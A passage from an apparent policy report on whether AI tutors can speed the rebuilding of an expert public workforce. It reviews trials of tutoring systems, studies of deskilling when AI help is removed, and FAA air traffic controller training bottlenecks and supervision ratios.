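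The Digital Tutor's gains looked smaller in everyday use. The Navy signed a contract in December 2014 to use it at its training school in Pensacola, Florida, and planned to train 800 students over three years. Navy News Service reported that the new course took 27 weeks, compared with 37 for the two courses it replaced. The tutor supplied only the middle part, between an introduction to the basics and training on the Navy's own applications. Saving ten weeks is useful, but it is much less than cutting years of training to months. The graduates may also have been better than their predecessors. The Navy planned to judge this from reports by the ships they joined.

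The VA paid for another version, which trained veterans for civilian computing jobs. Most of the veterans were unemployed, and few had any background in computing. *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* (Fletcher, 2017) reports that 97 of the first 100 completed the 18-week course. The 86 who looked for work started on an average salary of $73,000, which is typical for a technician with three to five years' experience.

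*Digital Tutor Veterans Pilot Program* (Lepper and Newkirk, 2017) reports lower pay. Its survey of 129 students found average starting pay of $54,500, rising to about $73,400 some three years later. The starting figure leaves out bonuses and share grants, which might explain some of the gap between the two accounts. But Newkirk worked for the developer, Acuitus, which had little reason to understate its graduates' pay, so the lower figure seems safer. Neither account includes a comparison group, and some of these veterans would presumably have found decent jobs anyway.

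A reader of SebastianG's *DARPA Digital Tutor* (2020), an essay about the project, asked whether anyone had checked that the skills carried over to other work. In a survey that partly answers this question, Lepper and Newkirk count almost 50 different job positions among the veterans who graduated, and describe several who did well on systems unlike those they had trained on. But these are success stories that the developer selected, not test results. The survey also mentions employers who doubted that six months of training could produce a senior technician and offered beginners' jobs instead.

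Most tutoring systems have raised test scores far less than the Digital Tutor did. Kulik and Fletcher reviewed 50 evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems in 2016 and found a typical effect size of 0.66. That would move an average learner to about the 75th percentile, which is a large gain by the standards of education research. An office could reasonably hope for a similar gain from a well-made tutor in a new subject, but it would almost certainly not match the Digital Tutor's effect size of 4.19.

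### Smaller gains in recent trials

Among recent trials, the one at Per Scholas, a US non-profit that trains adults for technology jobs, had the learners most like an office's recruits. Per Scholas worked with the American Institutes for Research (AIR) and the University of Memphis to build an intelligent tutoring system for its IT support course. In AIR's *Piloting Intelligent Tutoring Systems to Enhance Sectoral Training Programs*, an instructor praises the tutor for giving hints and letting learners find the answer themselves.

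The trial covered 2,543 learners in 134 cohorts. AIR's *Intelligent Tutoring Increases Workforce Certification Rates by 25%* reports that learners with access to the tutor were 25% more likely to earn the industry's standard certificate within a month of the end of the course. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 50%. Access made no difference to how many people completed the course or earned further certificates.

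The effect is surprisingly large for so little use. Per Scholas says that nearly half of the participants never used the tutor. Those who did averaged six sessions of 22 minutes, or a little over two hours. If access did nothing for people who never opened the program, the gain in percentage points among actual users must have been almost twice the average across all participants. One likely reason for the large effect is that the tutor was designed to prepare people for the practical questions in the certification exam. Two hours of practice on the right kind of question can raise an exam score without improving someone's wider ability as much.

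Employment would be a better measure, and AIR planned to publish employment and earnings results in May 2026. AIR's earlier page *Boosting Readiness for Tech Careers with Intelligent Tutoring* reports that graduates with a certificate were about 72% more likely to find a job within four months than those without one. But people who pass an exam may be stronger candidates to begin with, so we can't use that figure to work out how many graduates found jobs because of the tutor.

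Trials of language-model tutors have mostly involved children. One of the largest, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the education website Khan Academy, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The trial took place during daily sessions for pupils who needed extra help with mathematics, and the researchers set Khanmigo to coach pupils without giving them answers. Over a school year, pupils with access gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil to roughly the 53rd percentile.

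That small gain came from Khan Academy exercises and AI help combined. Oreopoulos and Low note that it is about the same as other research has found for Khan Academy practice without AI, so Khanmigo itself may have added very little. They attribute this to how little pupils used it. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days. Pupils asked for help in just 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made mistakes, and many of their messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

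In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Khan, prefers a different number from the same trial, an implied gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation. Khan has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but it is arguably the right one for an employer that can require people to use a tutor. It is still only about a fifth of the typical gain in Kulik and Fletcher's review.

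Low use was an even clearer problem in two trials of an AI reading tutor for young children, reported in *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026). Schools were supposed to set aside at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Among children expected to work on the program alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used it. Average use in this group, including those who never used it, was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, compared with the provider's recommended minimum of 30.

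Other children in these trials, who had a human helper to encourage them but not to teach reading, read 71% to 80% more stories on the program. But this added less than two hours of use over the whole trial, and their reading scores did not improve. Robinson and colleagues found that the children who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers already. In an office, the recruits who most need the practice might be the ones who skip it.

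A trial with better results kept people much more closely involved. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports this trial of a language model that Google had trained to teach. The trial ran for about two months in five British secondary schools, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils who got a mathematics question wrong on Eedi, an online learning platform, received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with the AI. A human tutor read every message from the AI before the pupil saw it and could change or replace it.

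The researchers then checked whether pupils could answer the first question on the next topic. Pupils who had chatted with the supervised AI got it right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor and 56.2% for those who had received a hint. The gap between the AI and the human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 percentage points in favour of the humans to 12.4 in favour of the AI. Even if the true gap is 5.5 points, the effect is small, at roughly 0.15 standard deviations.

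The tutors accepted 76.4% of the AI's messages with at most a trivial change, such as deleting an emoji. A later review found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. The tutors most often stepped in over pacing, because the AI kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience. This is encouraging evidence that a language model can teach accurately, but school mathematics has settled answers. LearnLM Team and Eedi also gave the model an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer. A benefits office would need experienced people to write equivalent explanations for its own work and to supervise the tutor.

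### Why the results differ so much

These tutors differ in more than their technology, as a comparison makes plain.

| Tutor | Learners | Typical use | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Tutor | Navy recruits | About 480 hours | Repairs to real network faults | 4.19 standard deviations above experienced technicians |
| Sherlock | Air Force technicians | 20 to 25 hours | Diagnosis of difficult, rare faults | About the same gain as four years on the job |
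| Per Scholas tutor | Adults training for IT support | About 2 hours among users | Industry certificate | 25% more likely to earn it |
| Khanmigo | Middle-school pupils | Messages on a third of practice days | General mathematics achievement | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in a year |
| LearnLM, supervised | Pupils aged 13 to 15 | A chat after a mistake | First question on the next topic | 66.2% correct, against 60.7% with human tutors |

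Time explains much of the difference in results. Sixteen weeks at six hours a day is about 480 hours, more than 200 times the roughly two hours that the average Per Scholas user spent on the tutor. But Sherlock produced striking results in 20 to 25 hours, so time can't be the whole explanation.

Results also depend on the choice of test. The Navy taught sailors to repair networks and then tested them on that skill. The people they were mainly compared with had spread nine years over many other duties. The pupils using Khanmigo took a general mathematics test. Scores on such a test depend on everything pupils have learnt since starting school, so a few months of extra practice can change them only slightly. An office could reasonably expect its results to be more like the Navy's in this respect, because it would train recruits for a particular job and judge them on it.

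The Navy's existing training was also weak. Before the Digital Tutor, recruits took a self-paced computer course, and its graduates scored so poorly in IDA's early tests that the evaluators stopped using them as a serious comparison. An agency with better existing training would gain less from the same tutor.

The sailors also had much more reason to care than middle-school pupils in an extra mathematics session, because they were on a full-time course with instructors in the room and their next posting depended on it. But even people who want a job may not use a tutor. Per Scholas's learners were adults trying to start a career, and nearly half of them ignored one that could have helped. Per Scholas concluded that people tend to stick with tools they already know, and that getting them to use a new one is a separate design problem. In a later pilot, it built an AI career coach into the course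 to test whether this worked better than letting learners choose when to use it.

Low use is probably the easiest of these problems for an employer to fix. The benefits office pays its recruits, so it can schedule four or five hours a day with the tutor and check that they do the work. Robinson and colleagues' trials suggest that scheduling the time won't be enough unless somebody makes sure people use it.

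It is much harder to design a tutor around expert knowledge after the experts have left. The Digital Tutor's makers had 24 excellent teachers to copy, and Sherlock's makers had experienced technicians to consult. An office that built its tutor while its examiners were still at work might cut years of learning to months, at least for the parts of the job that consist of analysing difficult files. An office that waited until the examiners had left, and then gave recruits a general-purpose chatbot, would have much less reason to expect them to learn that quickly.

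Recruits learning benefits work would also get less direct feedback than the Navy's sailors did. When a sailor repaired a network, the email started working again, so the sailor could see that the repair was right without relying on the tutor. A claimant may accept a wrong disability decision, or may appeal and wait months for a ruling. A recruit would therefore have to rely on the tutor, or on whoever wrote its answers, to know whether a practice claim had been decided correctly.

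## Whether the skill remains when the AI is gone

A recruit who decides claims well with an AI tutor helps rebuild the workforce only if they can also do so without it. Graduates of the Navy's Digital Tutor repaired networks without it, but the Los Angeles caseworkers' 40% gain in accuracy came while they still had their chatbot. When researchers take the AI away, they often find that people's scores with it poorly predicted what they can do alone.

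Much depends on whether the AI does the task for the learner or makes the learner do it. Suppose a recruit opens the file of the soldier with the lung disease. A drafting program would read the file and write a decision for the recruit to approve. A coaching program would prompt the recruit to work out which records are missing and what the regulations require, wait for a draft, and then point out that the recruit overlooked a comrade's letter. Both programs could run on the same language model and lead to the same decision, but only the coached recruit would have practised deciding a claim. An ordinary chatbot can work either way, depending on what the learner types.

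### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. All had used Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio. One task was to write a timer that ran alongside other functions, and the other was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read code that used it and find errors.

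The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The widely quoted "17% lower" is therefore a gap in percentage points, and the AI group's average was about a quarter lower than the other group's. The effect size was 0.74, which is large for a session of about an hour.

The AI users gained little in return. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did all complete both tasks, though, while four people in the other group did not. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

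The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had made more mistakes, typically three each compared with one in the AI group. Some of these mistakes came from misusing Trio, and fixing them meant understanding ideas that the quiz later tested. The gap should worry a benefits office, because examiners spend much of the day looking for problems in files.

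Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
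| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and they weren't slow. The 86% is higher still, but it comes from two people. The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, understanding the code seems to have mattered more than typing it, since people who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it in.

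The experiment's quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what the programmers would have remembered a month later. They earned a flat fee and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin didn't compare the AI with human help, and a colleague who hands over finished answers might harm learning just as much.

### Answers and hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a maths topic and the pupils then practised it. Some classes practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version set up to give hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI. Afterwards, all the pupils took a test on their own.

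Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse on the test. The hint version raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. However, The Hechinger Report's *Does AI actually help students learn?* points out that pupils with the hint version did no better on the test than pupils who had practised alone, so they had apparently learnt nothing extra. An office that judged its tutor by recruits' practice scores could badly overestimate how much they had learnt.

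Bastani and colleagues say pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", and many asked it for the answer. The chatbot also got only half the problems right and used the wrong method 42% of the time, according to The Hechinger Report. The researchers had supplied the hint version with correct solutions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the hints from the benefit of better answers.

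Wrong answers can't fully explain the loss, though. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant the correct solution to every problem and still found a loss. Adults worked through a series of fraction problems, some with the assistant and some without. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the better controlled of two such experiments, which had a final sample of 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last problems and those who had never had it solved 77%, an effect size of only 0.20. The earlier experiment found a much bigger gap, but its rules for excluding people had probably left more participants with weak mathematical skills in the AI group.

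Of the AI users, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on a test at the start, but the AI users had chosen how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

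People who had asked for answers also skipped more of the final problems, 13% compared with 7% for people who had never had AI. They had known how to handle fractions before the session, and 15 minutes with a chatbot can hardly have erased that. More likely they had missed some practice and lost patience. Similarly, an office recruit might know the regulations but pass every difficult claim to a supervisor.

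Putting a cost on AI help can discourage people from relying on it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) tested this with logic puzzles and found that people asked for help more often when it cost less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their assisted scores had overstated their ability. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

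In another experiment, people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it. The correlation between the two scores was −0.31 among 97 people (*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, 2026).

Only the people who had put their reasoning into words most often while working with the AI later did better alone than people who had never used it.

### Customer-service agents during outages

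The best evidence that people can learn from an AI while it helps them work comes from a call centre. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, many of whom had a tool that suggested replies during their typed chats. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The tool raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

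The tool sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to compare how fast agents worked without suggestions with how fast they had worked before they ever had the tool. Agents who had used it for only a month were hardly any faster during outages than they had been before. After three months, they were clearly faster.

Chats during outages were an estimated 15% to 25% shorter than before the tool arrived. This is a larger reduction than when the tool was working, but it doesn't show that agents did better without it. Outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and customers may have brought different problems on those days. The researchers also had no record of whether each of these chats solved the customer's problem, so the shorter chats may not have been better.

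Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start became faster during outages, while those who had often ignored the suggestions did not. This seems to contradict the experiment with programmers, in which people who handed their work to the AI learnt least. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents learnt by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. The agents were also picking up habits that people can learn by imitation, such as pausing to recap the conversation, whereas a programmer who pasted in working code could see that it ran but not why it worked.

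Recruits in a benefits office might learn to write clearer letters in the same way, from an AI's drafts. Deciding claims is more like the programmers' task, because recruits have to understand the reasons for a decision and may wait months to learn whether it was right.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

An office also needs to know whether experienced staff keep their skills while AI helps them, because those staff might later supervise the recruits. The most disputed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

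In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons to be cautious about the study. It was not a randomized comparison, and the earlier and later patients differed. It didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but that could have been chance, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That difference should have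 raised detection, so it strengthens the result.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may just have changed their habits. In reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study "hypothesis-generating".

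A Norwegian trial then found no such loss, but little learning either. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, then fell back to 36.3%. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, almost none of the gain remained.

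The two studies tested slightly different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. But some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did very few examinations in the final phase, one of them only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

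Neither study offers much evidence about an office that has relied on AI for ten years. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a closer case, from research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila on accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system wasn't AI, but the accountants were in much the same position as examiners who have spent years approving a machine's decisions.

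### Teaching and testing for unaided work

An office has the best chance of building independent skill if recruits decide each practice claim before the AI shows them anything. They should explain their reasons, get hints before answers, and correct their own mistakes where they can. They also need to see what happened to real claims like the ones they practised on, since feedback from customers seems to have helped the call-centre agents learn. Even then, the Turkish experiment suggests that a tutor can do no harm and still teach no more than ordinary practice, so the office has to measure the benefit for itself.

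The obvious test is to have recruits decide a set of unfamiliar claims without AI, and someone has to watch them. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers eventually switched to another platform for recruiting participants and checked screen recordings.

The office should repeat the test weeks or months later, because most of these experiments tested people soon after they had used the AI. It should also record how often recruits give up or refer a claim to someone else. It should not rely on asking recruits how much they have learnt, because the Turkish pupils with the hint version wrongly thought they had done better on the test.

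To find out whether the tutor helps, the office could randomly assign some recruits to train on the same claims without it. With 25 recruits in each group, the office could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. It would need nearly 400 in each group to detect a loss as small as the one in Liu and colleagues' better experiment. For this reason, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes tests that can distinguish a tutor that makes no practical difference from one whose effect is still unknown. If the office found no significant difference among 50 recruits, the tutor's effect would usually still be unknown.

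Testing should continue once recruits are doing real work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI off and audit results with and without it separately. A benefits office could do the same, but occasional days without AI may not show how recruits would cope after a permanent shutdown. People who expect the AI back tomorrow may put off difficult claims or pay less attention. Several weeks without it would be a better trial. An office that still trusts the old system could have it check those weeks' decisions before sending any letters.

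## How much of a rebuild is training

Suppose an AI tutor taught the benefits office's recruits twice as fast, and they kept the skill after the office switched the tutor off. The rebuild would still take more than half as long as before, because recruits also have to wait for background checks, a place on a course, and an experienced examiner with time to supervise them before they can work alone.

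Air traffic control is a useful test case because US reviewers have measured most of the stages between applying for the job and working unsupervised. AI hasn't taken over this job, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, still has roughly 11,000 fully qualified controllers who can teach newcomers. Even so, it employed about 6% fewer controllers in 2025 than in 2015, while air traffic had grown by about 10%.

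### From application to certification

GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) tracked people with no controller experience who applied between fiscal years 2017 and 2022. Applicants first take an aptitude test. High scorers get a tentative job offer, then go through medical and security checks. Those who pass attend the FAA Academy in Oklahoma City, where they learn the basics in classrooms and simulators.

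The FAA then sends them to an airport tower, to a radar room that handles traffic near airports, or to one of the 21 centres that mostly handle high-altitude flights. After more classroom and simulator work, they start directing real aircraft while an experienced controller supervises. They qualify on one position at a time, such as directing aircraft on the ground, and become fully certified once they have qualified on every position at the facility.

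| Stage | Typical length | People who got through | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | | 106,533 | |
| Take the aptitude test | 6 to 8 weeks for eligibility checks, before the FAA automated some of them | 32,615 | 69% |
| Get a tentative offer | | 9,107 | 72% |
| Accept it | | 8,442 | 7% |
| Pass medical and security checks | 4 to 8 months on average for the medical part | 4,619 | 45% |
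| Start at the Academy | | 3,964 | 14% |
| Finish the Academy | 4 to 6 months | 2,610 | 34% |
| Certify at a facility, or still be training there | 2.6 years on average | 2,258 | 14% |

Facility training takes 2.6 years on average, according to *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. GAO gives no average. The National Academies' average ranges from about two years at the simplest facilities to more than three at the most complex. FAA officials say the whole process, from application to certification, takes two to six years.

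About 96% of applicants were out of the process before the first lesson. Most of them never took the test or scored too low, so their exit doesn't mean thousands of controllers were lost. But 3,823 people who had passed the test and accepted an offer did not get through the medical and security checks, more than twice the 1,706 who dropped out or failed during training. Some were unfit for the job, but officials and applicants told GAO that the length of the medical process also drives people away.

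These counts are approximate because the FAA keeps its records in three databases with no common identifier, and GAO had to match people by name. More than half the applications came in 2022, after a recruitment drive, and only about 1% of those applicants have succeeded so far, compared with 3% or 4% in the earlier years. The last row of the table also includes people who were still training, some of whom will fail.

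The longest waits came from psychological evaluations. Many candidates who passed the first screening finished their medical clearance within a month or two, but those who needed a second evaluation waited more than two years on average. In August 2024 about 1,200 of the 2,600 candidates in the pipeline were in that queue. By June 2025 the FAA had cut the queue to about 1,000, even though the pipeline had grown to 4,600. It did this by adding staff, simplifying its reviews and paying outside evaluators closer to the market rate.

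Better administration has shortened other parts of hiring too. FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* reports that a new continuous process has cut hiring time by more than four months in some cases. The benefits office could save a similar amount of time without an AI tutor, although it might be able to use AI to process the paperwork.

### What tower simulators save

The FAA's tower simulators reproduce the view from a particular airport's tower, including its runways, taxiways and weather. Trainees use them to practise runway crossings and the standard phrases controllers use with pilots. In May 2025 the FAA announced that with a simulator, new hires complete training 27% quicker, saving around $55,000 each, and certified controllers moving to a new facility finish 21% quicker (FAA 2025). The announcement attributes both figures to "a 2021 study" but does not give the number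 of trainees or the comparison group. Towers with simulators might also have had more instructors or busier traffic, either of which could have distorted the result.

Later sources repeat the claim without testing it again. The National Academies took the 27% from an earlier FAA plan and described it as a reported figure. FAA's *Tower Simulation System (TSS)* (2025) says certification will be "almost 30%" faster. FAA (2026) says simulators can reduce training times by "up to 27 percent", which reads as a maximum, although the figure had seemed to be an average.

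An older FAA-sponsored trial, *Evaluation of an Out-of-the-Window Air Traffic Control Tower Simulation for Controller Training*, also found that simulator training was faster and more effective than traditional training. The simulator was a proof of concept that had never been used to train controllers before, so the trial is better evidence that simulators improve training than it is for any particular percentage.

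Newer data can't settle the matter either. 123ATC's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing Dashboard* (2026), an unofficial tracker, puts average training time in November 2026 at 1.0 years in towers and 2.7 in centres. The shorter time in towers is consistent with simulators working, but tower jobs may simply be quicker to learn. A better test would compare similar towers before and after they got a simulator. GAO found that the FAA doesn't consistently use its training data to check whether its changes work, and the FAA's July 2025 workforce plan dropped the published goal for the length of facility training.

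Even if the 27% is right, it applies only to towers. In fiscal year 2024, 59% of Academy students took the course for centres, where controllers work from radar screens. Centres are also where training has slowed, with facility training rising from 3.1 years for people hired in fiscal year 2010 to 4.3 years for those hired in 2019. The National Academies could not say why and urged the FAA to find out. Even at towers, many trainees can't easily use a simulator. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA seeks industry feedback on tower simulation system enhancement program* reports that controllers at 173 of the FAA's 264 towers have to travel to reach one.

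### How much a faster stage saves overall

A simple formula shows how much a faster stage shortens the whole process. If the stage takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is:

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

The first part is the time that stays the same, and the second is the time the faster stage still takes. Suppose a controller takes six years from application to certification, including 2.5 years of facility training, which is close to the National Academies' average. Then *p* is 2.5/6, or about 0.42. A 27% cut leaves 73% of the old training time, so *s* is 1/0.73, or about 1.37. The new total is 0.583 + 0.304, or about 0.89 of the old one. The simulator saves about eight months, or 11% of the six years. Even if facility training took no time, the other stages would still take three and a half years.

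The saving is similar for controllers who start at a small facility and later move to a busy one. The National Academies estimate that these controllers take 1.4 years to qualify at the first facility, stay another 1.9 years before moving, and need 1.6 years to qualify at the second. Including the wait before training, the total is 5.5 to 6.5 years from the tentative offer. Cutting the first training period by 27% and the second by 21% would save eight or nine months, or 11% to 13%. That estimate is high, because many of the busy facilities use radar, and controllers can't learn radar work on a tower simulator.

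At a tower where facility training takes only a year, a 27% cut would save about three months. The FAA has saved some applicants more time than that by changing its hiring process.

In an invented timeline for the benefits office, hiring and checks take six months, classes take four, and supervised practice takes 14. A tutor that taught the classes four times as fast would save three of the 24 months, and a simulator that cut supervised practice by 27% would save nearly four. Even a classroom gain as large as the one the Navy's Digital Tutor achieved would leave most of the two years unchanged.

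The formula describes one recruit's wait, but the office has to produce thousands of examiners. It can overlap the stages by running checks on the second group while the first trains. Slow checks therefore delay the first graduates, but the number of examiners who qualify each year depends on whichever stage can handle the fewest people.

Good teaching could also help by reducing failures. About a third of the people who started at the FAA Academy didn't finish. Halving that loss would have produced about 3,290 graduates from the same intake instead of 2,610, or 26% more, even if the course took just as long. But a tutor might not achieve this, and the one at Per Scholas didn't change how many learners completed the course.

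### The shortage of people who can supervise

In its 2026 plan, the FAA calls training capacity "the primary constraint on workforce growth". The National Academies say the main cause of this constraint is a shortage of former controllers willing to teach. Nearly all the trainers at the FAA Academy in Oklahoma City are past 56, the age limit for working controllers, and many other former controllers don't want to go there for a part-time job.

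Hiring more retired controllers would help only with the early stages of training. They teach classes and run simulators at about 150 facilities, but only working controllers can supervise trainees who are directing live traffic, because retired controllers are not FAA employees and don't know the facility's current practice. The FAA is also reluctant to move working controllers to the Academy, because their own facilities are short of staff. A benefits office would have the same difficulty with retired examiners, who could mark practice claims but might not know this year's law and would no longer have the authority to sign decisions.

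Trainee controllers seem to receive little training each week. NATCA's *National Training Initiative* (2025) describes a joint scheme between the controllers' union and the FAA that sets expectations for training hours. In the first 11 months of 2024, trainees received an average of 319.5 hours each, or just under seven hours a week. The true weekly figure was probably higher because some trainees joined partway through the year, but trainees must still have spent much of their working time on other things.

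Trainees have to keep practising the work they have already qualified to do, and the National Academies say that a short-staffed facility may keep them on it instead of moving them to the next position. An office with a backlog would be strongly tempted to do the same. A recruit who qualified on simple claims in month three might still be deciding only simple claims in month 15.

### Rebuilding from 50 experts

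How fast a workforce can grow depends on how many trainees each expert can supervise. In an illustration with invented numbers, an agency has 5,000 posts to fill and 50 experts left. Each expert supervises two trainees for two years. Nobody leaves, and every trainee passes and becomes a supervisor in the next round.

The number of qualified people triples in each round because every expert trains two new colleagues. If the agency starts with *E* experts and every qualified person supervises *k* trainees per round, it has *E* × (1 + *k*)ⁿ qualified people after *n* rounds.

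| Completed rounds | Two trainees per expert | Six trainees per expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 150 | 350 |
| 2 | 450 | 2,450 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 17,150 |
| 4 | 4,050 | |
| 5 | 12,150 | |

If each expert supervises two trainees, the agency fills its posts in the fifth round, after ten years. If AI allowed each expert to supervise six, the agency would need three rounds, or six years. If each round were also 27% shorter, it would finish in about 4.4 years. With the shorter rounds but still two trainees per expert, it would take 7.3 years. In this example, helping experts supervise more people saves more time than helping trainees learn faster.

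The assumptions are optimistic. If a third of trainees failed, the agency would need six rounds instead of five, which would take 12 years. Some good examiners are poor teachers, and newly qualified ones may not be ready to supervise anyone.

Two trainees per expert may already be too many for some jobs. According to *The Federal Aviation Administration's 10-Year Strategy for the Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2009), trainees had averaged 26% of the FAA's controllers over 40 years and had never exceeded 50%. In the illustration they make up 67%, or 86% with six trainees per expert. The FAA's percentages reflect how many trainees it needed as well as how many it could handle, so they aren't a hard limit. But MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, warned that running a facility gets harder as the ratio of trainees to certified controllers rises. With one trainee per expert, the FAA's historical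 maximum, the agency in the illustration would need seven rounds, or 14 years.

The FAA has had to rebuild on a large scale once before, after losing half its controllers to a strike in 1981. During the 1980s it hired between 1,800 and 3,400 trainees a year. About 67% of the people it hired after the strike had no experience in aviation, compared with 30% before, according to the National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997). The recovery was hard, but the FAA still had one experienced controller for each one it had lost, while the illustrated agency has one experienced person for every hundred posts.

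An agency that kept 500 experts, each with two trainees, would fill its posts in three rounds. That is as fast as keeping 50 experts with six trainees each, and it doesn't require AI to help with supervision. But the agency would have to pay for the larger core of experts while AI did most of the work.

Whether AI could raise the number to six depends on what it does. A simulator could prepare recruits so well that each needed fewer hours with an expert. A benefits office could also have AI read recruits' draft decisions and pass only the doubtful ones to an examiner. That would save the examiner a lot of time, but the examiner wouldn't see any mistakes in the drafts the AI didn't pass on.

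This is especially risky in a rebuild, because each round of trainees helps supervise the next. With six trainees per expert, 300 of the 350 supervisors after the first round would have learnt with the AI checking their work. After the second round, 2,400 of 2,450 would have. If the AI consistently missed one kind of error, nearly everyone in the agency might come to see it as normal practice.

With no experts left to supervise trainees, the number of experts stays at zero, however fast each round of training is. The agency could try to borrow or hire experts from elsewhere, but that supply can be unreliable. At the FAA, the share of new trainees who had already worked as controllers fell from 37% in fiscal year 2019 to 20% in 2023, and officials told GAO that fewer people were leaving the military jobs where they learn the work. If an agency can't find outside experts, the AI has to supervise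 the trainees itself, which brings back the dependence on AI that the rebuild was supposed to end.

### Which public jobs would gain most

Faster teaching helps most in jobs where people spend most of their preparation learning rules or procedures and can soon see whether they are right. It helps least where they mainly need clearance, supervised practice, or other people's trust. The table sorts some public jobs on that basis. It uses measured training times only for controllers and otherwise relies on what each job involves.

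| Job | What probably takes most of the time | What faster teaching could do |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone adviser on taxes or benefits | Learning the rules and how to explain them | Shorten most of the preparation |
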